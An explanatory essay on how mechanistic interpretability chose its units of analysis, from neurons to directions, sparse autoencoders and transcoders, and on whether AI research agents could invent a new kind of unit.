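# Can AI research agents invent new units of analysis for neural networks?

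## What is a unit of analysis, and what counts as inventing one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the network produces the right outputs. A person who reads the numbers learns almost nothing about why the network gives the answers it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what happens inside a trained network between input and output.

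Interpretability researchers usually begin by dividing a network into parts. Each part is a unit of analysis, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes as a smaller part of a network "that can have an independent meaning". Early work mostly used single neurons. Researchers have since moved to other units, and in 2026 they disagree about which is right. Language models have also begun to run interpretability experiments themselves. Could they invent a new kind of unit, or can they only work with the ones people give them? To answer that, we need to define some terms and set a standard for what counts as an invention.

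### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. The first input is 1 if a text mentions a cat and 0 if it doesn't. The second input does the same for cars. Each neuron multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight for that input, and adds up the results. The neuron's activation is the number it passes on, which is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and people also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers a layer produces. Neuron 1 has a weight of 2 for cats and 1 for cars, and neuron 2 has a weight of 1 for cats and 2 for cars. To get the output, the network doubles neuron 1's activation and subtracts neuron 2's. A positive output means "this text mentions a cat".

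| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat direction | Car direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| a car | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is right every time, but neither neuron stands for cats, because both respond to both topics. When one neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things, it is called polysemantic. Polysemanticity is common in real networks.

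The two "direction" columns describe the same activations along other axes. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's neurons, treated as one quantity. Twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2, divided by three, gives 1 whenever the text mentions a cat and 0 otherwise. Twice neuron 2 minus neuron 1, divided by three, does the same for cars. Either pair of columns is enough to compute the other. For example, neuron 1 is twice the cat direction plus the car direction.

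The sum and difference of the two neurons also give an exact description. The sum is 3 for one topic and 6 for two, so it counts topics, and the difference is 1 for a cat alone and −1 for a car alone. The reason to prefer the cat direction is how the network uses it: the output is simply three times the cat direction, whereas predicting the output from the sum and difference requires both. In 2022 Chris Olah made the general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* by comparing interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Activations are like the program's memory and weights are like its instructions. The engineer has to work out how to divide the memory into variables, and a variable gets its meaning from the operations that use it.

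In some places, it does matter to the computation which axes are the neurons, because the rule that turns negative sums into zero acts on each neuron separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the residual stream, the running total that the layers of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) read from and add to. No operation there singles out particular axes, and rotating them does not change the relevant computation. In the cat-and-car network, no sum is ever negative, so the rule never has any effect, which is why the choice of axes for describing the network stays so open.

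A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. The circuit for spotting cats contains both neurons and all six weights when its parts are neurons. It then includes a car's effects on the output, which are to add 2 through neuron 1 and subtract 2 through neuron 2. If we use directions as the parts instead, the circuit leaves out cars and is a single path from the cat input through the cat direction to the output.

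### What the choice of unit decides

The choice of unit affects how researchers label the parts of a network. If the units are neurons, the labels in the small network have to be "mostly cats, some cars" and "mostly cars, some cats". The choice also affects the results of experiments. Researchers often test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means setting it to zero and watching the output. Suppose the network is given a text about a car, for which the correct output is 0. Ablating neuron 1 changes the output to −2, and ablating neuron 2 changes it to 2, so a careful experimenter would report that both neurons matter for car texts and push the output in opposite directions. In an equally sound experiment that ablates the car direction and leaves the cat direction alone, the output stays at 0.

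The choice of unit also determines what researchers report as missing. Someone who searches this network for a cat neuron will find none and might well conclude that the network has no cat detector, even though its output depends on one for every text.

The number of candidates also depends on the kind of unit. A layer with *n* neurons has *n* single neurons, 2ⁿ possible groups of them, and infinitely many directions. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that researchers can test every neuron in turn, but to find directions they generally have to learn extra weights that are not part of the original network, and learning these weights introduces its own errors.

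Some facts can't be expressed at all in the wrong unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose each word contributes a fixed list of numbers and a sentence is their sum. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, and better measurement can't recover who chases whom. McCoy and colleagues instead use as their unit a word tied to a role, such as "cats" as subject. When they replaced several networks' internal representations with ones built from such pairs, the networks' behaviour barely changed. They could also edit the representation of a sentence about a clever doctor and a lawyer so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

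The field's main word for its units, "feature", has no stable meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses, including single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a circuit, and treats the inconsistency as a sign of real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats these descriptions as compatible and working at different scales. The second view is clearly correct for the cat-and-car network, since both accounts of it are true, but the two accounts still lead to different experiments and reports.

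### What a research agent does

A research agent is a language model that carries out experiments, from planning to reporting, with little or no human help between steps. Typically, a person writes a brief that names a network, a question, some software tools, a limit on computing time and often a score to improve. The model proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it on a connected computer, reads the resulting numbers and error messages, and decides what to try next. After many rounds it writes up the result, and a person or another model checks it.

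The brief usually includes a framework, meaning the units, measurements and success criteria that the research takes as given. If the tools list neurons, the findings will be about neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, either the description or the decomposition may be wrong. An agent can revise a description in its next round with almost no effort. Revising the decomposition probably means rewriting the tools, and perhaps the score as well, so agents would probably do it less often even if they could.

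People's early plans for automation showed the same tendency. Mueller and colleagues wrote that there are "almost certainly better causal mediators" still to find, using "mediator" to mean a unit that carries the influence of an input to the output. In the same paper, they suggested using language models to generate hypotheses at scale about the role of particular mediators, and they listed the search for new kinds of mediator as a separate item.

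### Settings, methods and units

Suppose an agent is studying the small network neuron by neuron. Changing the level at which it counts a neuron as active would be tuning a setting. Labelling neurons by what ablation does to the output, instead of by the texts that excite them most, would be a method change, which is a better way to find or measure units of a kind already defined. The agent could also define directions, use them instead of neurons as the parts, and explain with them why both neurons seemed to respond to both topics. That would be a unit change if nobody had supplied the idea of a direction.

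Mueller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between choosing a type of mediator and searching among mediators of that type. William Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes a real example of a change in method. Mayner kept an existing technique for splitting a network's weights into small pieces and varied only the similarity measure used to group the pieces into mechanisms. A simpler measure performed better than the one Mayner had expected to be best. That result is useful, but the experiment didn't introduce a new kind of piece.

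Finding a new instance of a unit, even a surprising one, is not a unit change either. Once researchers have the idea of a direction, finding the cat direction applies that idea, much as finding a new species of beetle applies the idea of a species. Mueller and colleagues describe a case from a network that plays the board game Othello. One team had looked inside the network for a record of black and white pieces. Another team later found that it represents pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's", with the labels switching every turn. This finding corrected researchers' view of what the network represents, but it did not give them a new kind of part.

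A unit change has to supply a definition, a measurement and an explained anomaly. The definition must specify when two instances are the same. This is trivial for neurons (same place in the same layer) and easy for directions (same weights, up to overall scale), but hard for features. Olah called a satisfying definition "surprisingly hard" to find, because if any function of the input counts as a feature, then a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a car detector. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and they add that any structure researchers find may be one of several for the same concept. A workable requirement is therefore that two laboratories should be able to tell whether they have found the same thing, since a very strict one would exclude units that people use every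 day.

The measurement has to let someone other than the inventor identify the unit in a network and quantify it. The anomaly is a result that the current framework did not predict and cannot easily accommodate. Requiring the new unit to account for it rules out mere renaming. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* parodies what happens when the right concept is missing. In its example, an observer sees a quantity rise when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and decides that the quantity, which a physicist would recognise as entropy, must be polysemantic.

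This is a working criterion, not one the field has adopted, and "cannot easily absorb" leaves room for borderline cases. For example, a defender of plain word-vectors could handle "cats chase dogs" by adding one concept for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues consider this reply and think it unlikely, since the network would need a separate entry for every pairing of word and role. They also report that their role-based description still works for pairings they left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. That seems like enough to call the role-based unit a different kind of unit, but someone more willing to keep adding concepts to the old account could reasonably disagree.

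### Kuhn's revolutions and Boden's three kinds of creativity

The distinction resembles an earlier one by Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* divided the history of a science into normal and revolutionary periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in normal science, researchers solve puzzles with familiar methods and a reasonable expectation of success. They ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can. When especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence, and a revolution may replace their shared theories, instruments and standards. Tuning and method changes belong to normal science. A unit change is a step towards revolutionary science, though usually a much smaller one than Kuhn had in mind, since researchers still study neurons.

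Kuhn thought that normal science progresses only because scientists are strongly committed to their framework, so staying within its brief does not by itself make an agent a bad scientist. He also held that no rules determine how serious an anomaly is, which is a reason not to treat the criterion above as a checklist.

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* holds that it has no settled framework yet. Lee Sharkey's 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* replies that it has one, with smaller waves inside it, and that the latest wave is in crisis. To resolve the crisis, the essay suggests splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. A reader parodied this in the comments, rewriting the essay's closing argument to promote a new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition" while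 insisting that it was no such thing. The parody is fair because new paradigms are easy to claim, which is a reason to ask for a definition, a measurement and an anomaly instead.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden classifies novelty by how a person or program produces it. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds out what an accepted style of thinking allows, and transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her example of transformation is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up aromatic chemistry. *Creativity in a Nutshell*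 compares exploration to driving down an unfamiliar road that was already on the map, a small change in style to adding a roof extension to a cottage, and a deep change to re-routing the motorway.

A unit change is closest to what Boden calls transformation. The match is loose because Boden's categories describe how an idea comes about, while the criterion here describes what the idea does once it exists. An agent could also reach a new unit by combination, taking a tool from one field into another. People did this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a few entries from a large dictionary of directions and grew out of older work in neuroscience and signal processing. Boden also concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something new. Some theorists go further and treat transformation as exploration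 of a space of possible rules. Boden answers that exploration leaves the starting rules alone, while transformation alters some of them. For an agent, the corresponding check is whether the new unit was already among the options that its tools or brief allowed.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them, which she calls P-creative (for psychological), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she calls H-creative (for historical). The field would benefit only from a historically new unit, but a psychologically new one would be enough to show ability. An agent that arrived at directions without ever having encountered them would show that it can invent a unit, even though the field already has directions. It is hard to establish that a language model has never encountered an idea, because it has trained on a large share of the published literature. Historical novelty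 is easier to check but still easy to get wrong. For example, the word-and-role unit in McCoy and colleagues' 2026 paper comes from a proposal that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's coauthors, published in 1990.

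## What moved the field from neurons to sparse features and transcoders?

Neurons were the obvious first unit of analysis because they are the parts engineers build, they are easy to list, and neuroscientists had assumed for about a century that understanding a brain meant finding out what its individual cells respond to. Early results were encouraging. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected text-processing networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

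Between 2017 and 2025, researchers changed the unit of analysis three times, first to directions, then to sparse features and then to transcoder latents. These changes came about in different ways, which matters for judging whether a research agent could have made them.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The trouble with using neurons as the unit of analysis appeared in a project that was otherwise going well. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of these neurons detect curves at a particular angle, and the evidence for this is strong. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also set the weights of a blank circuit by hand, following their theory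 of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the originals.

A neuron labelled 4e:55 did not fit. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The natural way to rescue the framework is to suppose that cats and cars share some subtle visual property and that the neuron detects it. The team tested this by generating images from scratch to excite the neuron as much as possible. They got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. (Researchers offered another reading of this neuron in 2026, which the next section covers.)

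Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for tracing circuits. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

The explanation came from tracing how InceptionV1 represents cars. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already detected cars separately, the mixing was not a failure to tell them apart from dogs. The team called this mixing superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can still determine which is present.

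### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to keep track of six topics. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each topic can switch on its own pair. Cats switch on neurons 1 and 2, cars switch on 1 and 3, and so on. Every neuron now responds to three unrelated topics, so all four are polysemantic.

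As in the cat-and-car network, the cat detector is a direction. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 2 for cats, 1 for the four topics that share a neuron with cats, and 0 for the remaining topic. A neuron in the next layer can subtract 1 from this total and replace negative results with 0, so that it outputs 1 for cats and 0 for every other topic.

This only works if topics rarely coincide. If a text mentions both cats and the topic on neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons activate, producing the same activations as a text about cars and the topic on neurons 2 and 4. The hypothesis therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input. A large layer also helps, because a layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

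If the hypothesis is right, the direction is the natural unit, because each feature has one direction, while each neuron contributes to many. Researchers could also adopt directions without giving up earlier findings such as curve detectors, because a single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other neuron.

The idea that directions can represent concepts predates 2020. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and others reported that arithmetic works on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language-processing networks learn for words. In their example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that a difference such as gender corresponds to a consistent direction, though later researchers questioned how reliable the arithmetic is. The idea that a network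 can distribute a concept across many units is older still, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

The first new unit was borrowed, and *Zoom In*'s original contribution was to explain a known anomaly. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert had described the cat-and-car neuron in November 2017, in an article about generating images to visualise features. The *Zoom In* team found the explanation a little over two years later by reading weights. A derivation came in 2022, when the group built a toy model that learned superposition in training. *Zoom In* labelled its claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

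The 2020 proposal gave no method for finding the directions of features that nobody had thought of. A researcher could look for a car direction, for example, but would first have to suspect that the network represents cars.

### Learning a dictionary

One attempt to get around this was to train networks without superposition, so that each neuron would represent a single feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave up on this approach. Even when they trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, the neurons were still polysemantic.

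A network with a single on-off neuron shows that superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemanticity. Suppose texts come in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, and each kind determines the next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. The explanation that the field was building on was therefore incomplete, though still useful.

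Another option was dictionary learning, a family of methods for describing data as sums of a few entries from a long list. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic versions but settled on a simpler one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

An SAE is a second network that works on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a layer's activations *x*, subtracts a constant, multiplies by learned weights, adds another constant and replaces negative results with zero. This gives a code *f* with one number for each of the dictionary's *m* entries. In a well-trained SAE, most of these numbers are zero on any given input. The decoder then multiplies each number by that entry's direction *d* and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

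x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible on average, while leaving the original network alone:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the codes that weight the dictionary's directions, and λ sets its strength. Every direction has length 1, so the SAE can't lower the penalty by pairing tiny codes with very long directions.

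In the cat-and-car network from the first section, a text about a cat gives the activations (2, 1). If the dictionary's entries are the two neurons, the code for this text adds up to 3. If the dictionary instead has an entry that points along (2, 1), the pattern that cats produce, the code is a single number, √5, or about 2.24. The penalty therefore correctly favours the cat entry over the neurons.

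A text about both topics gives (3, 3). With one entry for cats and one for cars, its code adds up to 4.47. Adding an entry that points along (1, 1) would lower this to 4.24. An SAE with room for three entries therefore does best with one for cats alone, one for cars alone and one for the combination, even though the network makes no use of the combination. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their smallest dictionary had one entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The next larger dictionary had three such entries, and the one after that had many more. They suspected that the penalty sometimes pushes too far towards sparsity, though they also thought that the network probably represents some combinations separately.

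### Zero for neurons, twelve for features

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations and mostly studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries. One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

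To find out whether typical entries were this clear, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score, from 0 to 14, combines confidence in an interpretation, how well the interpretation matches the text that activates the unit and the unit's effect on the output, and how specific it is. The median was 12 for sparse features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

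Automated tests also favored features over neurons, but by a smaller margin. The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit and then use that explanation to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap in the human scores is so large that having a single rater, who was also an author, probably doesn't matter much. A more important concern is that a feature can be interpretable without the network using it. The team checked for this in several ways. For instance, removing the Arabic feature made the network worse at predicting Arabic. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions, so the dictionary misses about a fifth of that contribution.

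The team had no single metric for judging a dictionary's quality. They tried a measure from information theory, but it did not track interpretability, so they relied instead on inspecting features, counting how often they fired, checking the reconstruction error and testing on toy models where they knew the answer. In 2023 nobody knew how to define a score for this problem that a research agent could work to improve, and an agent told to minimise reconstruction error would have had no reason to use a sparse dictionary.

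This move took the longest. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared more than three years after superposition was named, and a working way to list features came about six years after the cat-and-car neuron was first described. The unit was also borrowed, after much trial and error. Other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders on word vectors, and sparse coding itself is decades old. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on the approach while Bricken's group was still exploring it as one of several. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reached very similar results in parallel.

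By the standard in the first section, SAEs look more like a method change than their reputation suggests. The definition (a feature is a direction) and the anomaly it explained both date from 2020, and SAEs supplied the missing measurement. Together, the 2020 work and SAEs seem to form one complete change of unit, which several groups developed over a number of years. An agent that made only one of these contributions would have done something important but would not have met the standard.

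### From stored activations to computation

An SAE takes in a layer's activations and reconstructs them, so it describes what the network has stored at one point but not how the network computed it. In a transformer, most neurons are in multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process information at each position in the text, while attention layers move information between positions. To trace a circuit from one sparse feature to a later one, a researcher has to account for what the MLPs in between compute.

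Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example of why it is hard to trace how features affect each other through an MLP. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, helps to activate a feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether there are texts where the Polish surname has no effect, because the effect of one feature on another depends on which neurons are active on a given text. Working from the weights is no easier, since a typical feature is spread over many neurons. When Nanda replicated the results of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, only 4% of the features could be explained well by a single neuron each, and 92% drew on too many neurons to list usefully.

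A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder as an SAE. The difference is in the training target. It takes in the MLP's input *x* and has to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Each entry, or latent, now describes a step of computation that adds a particular pattern to the output when another pattern appears in the input. Together, the latents can replace the MLP, so researchers no longer need to analyze its neurons.

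This makes connections between latents easy to calculate. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation, which varies with the text, times a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. Because it depends only on the weights, researchers can use it to answer the question about surnames for every text at once, to the extent that the transcoder accurately copies the MLP.

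The idea of training a sparse network to predict later activations instead of the current ones appeared in print three months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contained a few paragraphs on it, in notes that the company asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team had found interpretable features this way but could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's. Another group had suggested much the same thing under the name "MLP stretchers".

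Five months later, Dunefsky and colleagues made a detailed comparison. They mixed 50 random transcoder latents with 50 random SAE features and rated them without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the latents and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Being about equally interpretable was enough, because transcoders were meant to make circuits easier to trace without losing clarity.

They also tried to infer what latents respond to from their connections alone, without reading the text that activates them. For one latent in GPT-2 small, an early language model, they traced connections back to semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and they confirmed this when they checked the text.

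Researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders because they could see from the design of an SAE that it describes states and not computations, not because of a surprising experiment. Of the changes in this history, this one comes closest to a deduction, since the remedy followed almost directly from the limitation. It is also the easiest to imagine a research agent making, because it involves changing the target in an existing loss, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results on existing tests. Whether it counts as a full unit change depends on whether a unit's inability to express something is an anomaly. Under a strict reading, that inability is not an anomaly, because nobody had expected SAE features to describe computations.

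### Transcoders become the nodes of a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (March 2025) used transcoders to diagram how a language model arrives at a particular word. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. This shortens the circuits, because a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times.

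The researchers first replaced all of a model's MLPs with latents. The largest version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because they left out prompts where the original was very confident, but the replacement still often gives a different answer. So for each prompt they study, they add the remaining errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the output match the original's exactly.

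An attribution graph has nodes for the active latents, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and arrows for their effects on one another. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

Their graph for 36 + 59 shows Claude 3.5 Haiku using parallel paths, with some latents tracking the rough size of the sum and others tracking the last digits, together giving 95. Matching the model's output does not guarantee matching its mechanism, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph seems to identify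 the right paths but to be less reliable about exactly what happens along them.

Like neurons, some latents respond to unrelated things. One latent in the graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan responds even more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues kept such latents and grouped related ones by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

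The approach spread quickly. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of publicly available models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The first graphs took attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain them. Anyone who gives a research agent these tools has already chosen its unit of analysis.

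### Neurons inside the transcoders

The case against neurons now looks weaker than it did in 2023. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked the latents of 13 public transcoders against the neurons they were supposed to improve on. Many latents were each a near copy of a single neuron, with almost the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

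Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and corrects their combined output with one learned adjustment. It matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it was worse at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn has little to do with the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they added the adjustment.

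Their results also help explain the score of 0 for neurons. When they looked only at the text that activates a neuron most strongly, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. Across the full range of activations, neurons were clearly harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately sampled the full range, because polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to a single concept if you look only at their strongest activations. That was a reasonable choice, but it means that part of the gap between 0 and 12 comes from counting weak activations, which usually have less effect on the output.

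Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and say that only the latents that copy single neurons reappear when they retrain a transcoder from a different random start. Their results support this for small dictionaries, where copies make up 78% of the latents that reappear. In their largest dictionary, with about a million latents, the figure is 48%, so roughly half of the latents that reappear are not neuron copies.

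Transcoders still find things that neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked what activated them most strongly. It was the right phrase 76% of the time for the latents and almost never for the neurons.

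## What has been proposed since sparse features ran into trouble?

From 2023 onwards, researchers repeatedly found that dictionaries of directions behaved in ways that a network's real parts should not. The overlap between transcoder latents and neurons was one of the later findings. Some researchers tried to repair the sparse autoencoder (SAE), while others proposed different units. In October 2026, one of the people who had made the original case against neurons argued for going back to them.

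### What sparse dictionaries get wrong

Bricken and colleagues, whose work made SAEs popular, also found the first sign of trouble. When they enlarged their dictionary, one feature for base64 text became three. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, nobody can say how many a layer has.

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and others looked for SAE entries that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not respond to the word "short", which had its own entry. They confirmed the pattern on hundreds of SAEs.

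The sparsity penalty produces these gaps. Suppose a network marks every word that starts with S along one direction and "short" along a perpendicular one, each with strength 1. An SAE whose entries match these two directions needs two codes of 1 to rebuild the activations for "short", a total of 2. If the "short" entry instead tilts halfway towards the S direction, a single code of √2, or about 1.41, rebuilds them. Training therefore favours the tilted entry, and the S entry stops activating on "short". Someone who uses the S entry as a detector will miss that word, and won't discover the gap by reading the texts that do activate the entry.

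Dictionaries also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer of a language model usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most SAE papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which hid how large it was. Loss gets harder to reduce as a model improves, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported is a linear score. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2024 transcoder paper, broadly agreed with Bushnaq but replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult for most models, so the estimate is rough.

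Language models represent some quantities using more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and others found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. One of them, Mistral 7B, correctly answered 31 of 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday is", and the researchers could change its answers by moving its activations around the circle.

In 2025 Thomas Heap and others trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and an automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain regions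 that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

The activations of a random network still carry information about the latest word in its input. An SAE can use that information to produce an entry for a particular word, which a reader will rate as completely clear. In the transcoder study by Shabalin and Piotrowski, latents that did not copy a neuron also moved less from their random starting values during training than latents that did. So a good interpretability score is weak evidence that an entry is something the network learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives, which would change the standards for explanations but not the unit of analysis.

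### Splitting up the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) start from a network's weights, whereas SAEs and transcoders start from its activations. They object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, so it is hard to tell which weights perform the step a latent describes. This makes it hard to edit a network precisely or predict how it will behave on unfamiliar text.

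Their unit is the parameter component, one of several pieces that sum to the network's weights. In practice they work with smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to one weight matrix, the table of weights connecting one set of numbers to the next, and each has rank one, which means that it looks for one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. If *v* is the pattern it looks for and *u* is the pattern it writes, then the matrix *W* is

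W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle handle superposition.

The cat-and-car network from the first section shows how this works. Its first weight matrix splits into two pieces. The cat piece adds 2 to neuron 1 and 1 to neuron 2 when a text mentions a cat. The car piece adds 1 to neuron 1 and 2 to neuron 2 when a text mentions a car. The output is twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2, so the car piece's contribution cancels exactly. A researcher can therefore delete all or part of the car piece on any text without changing the output.

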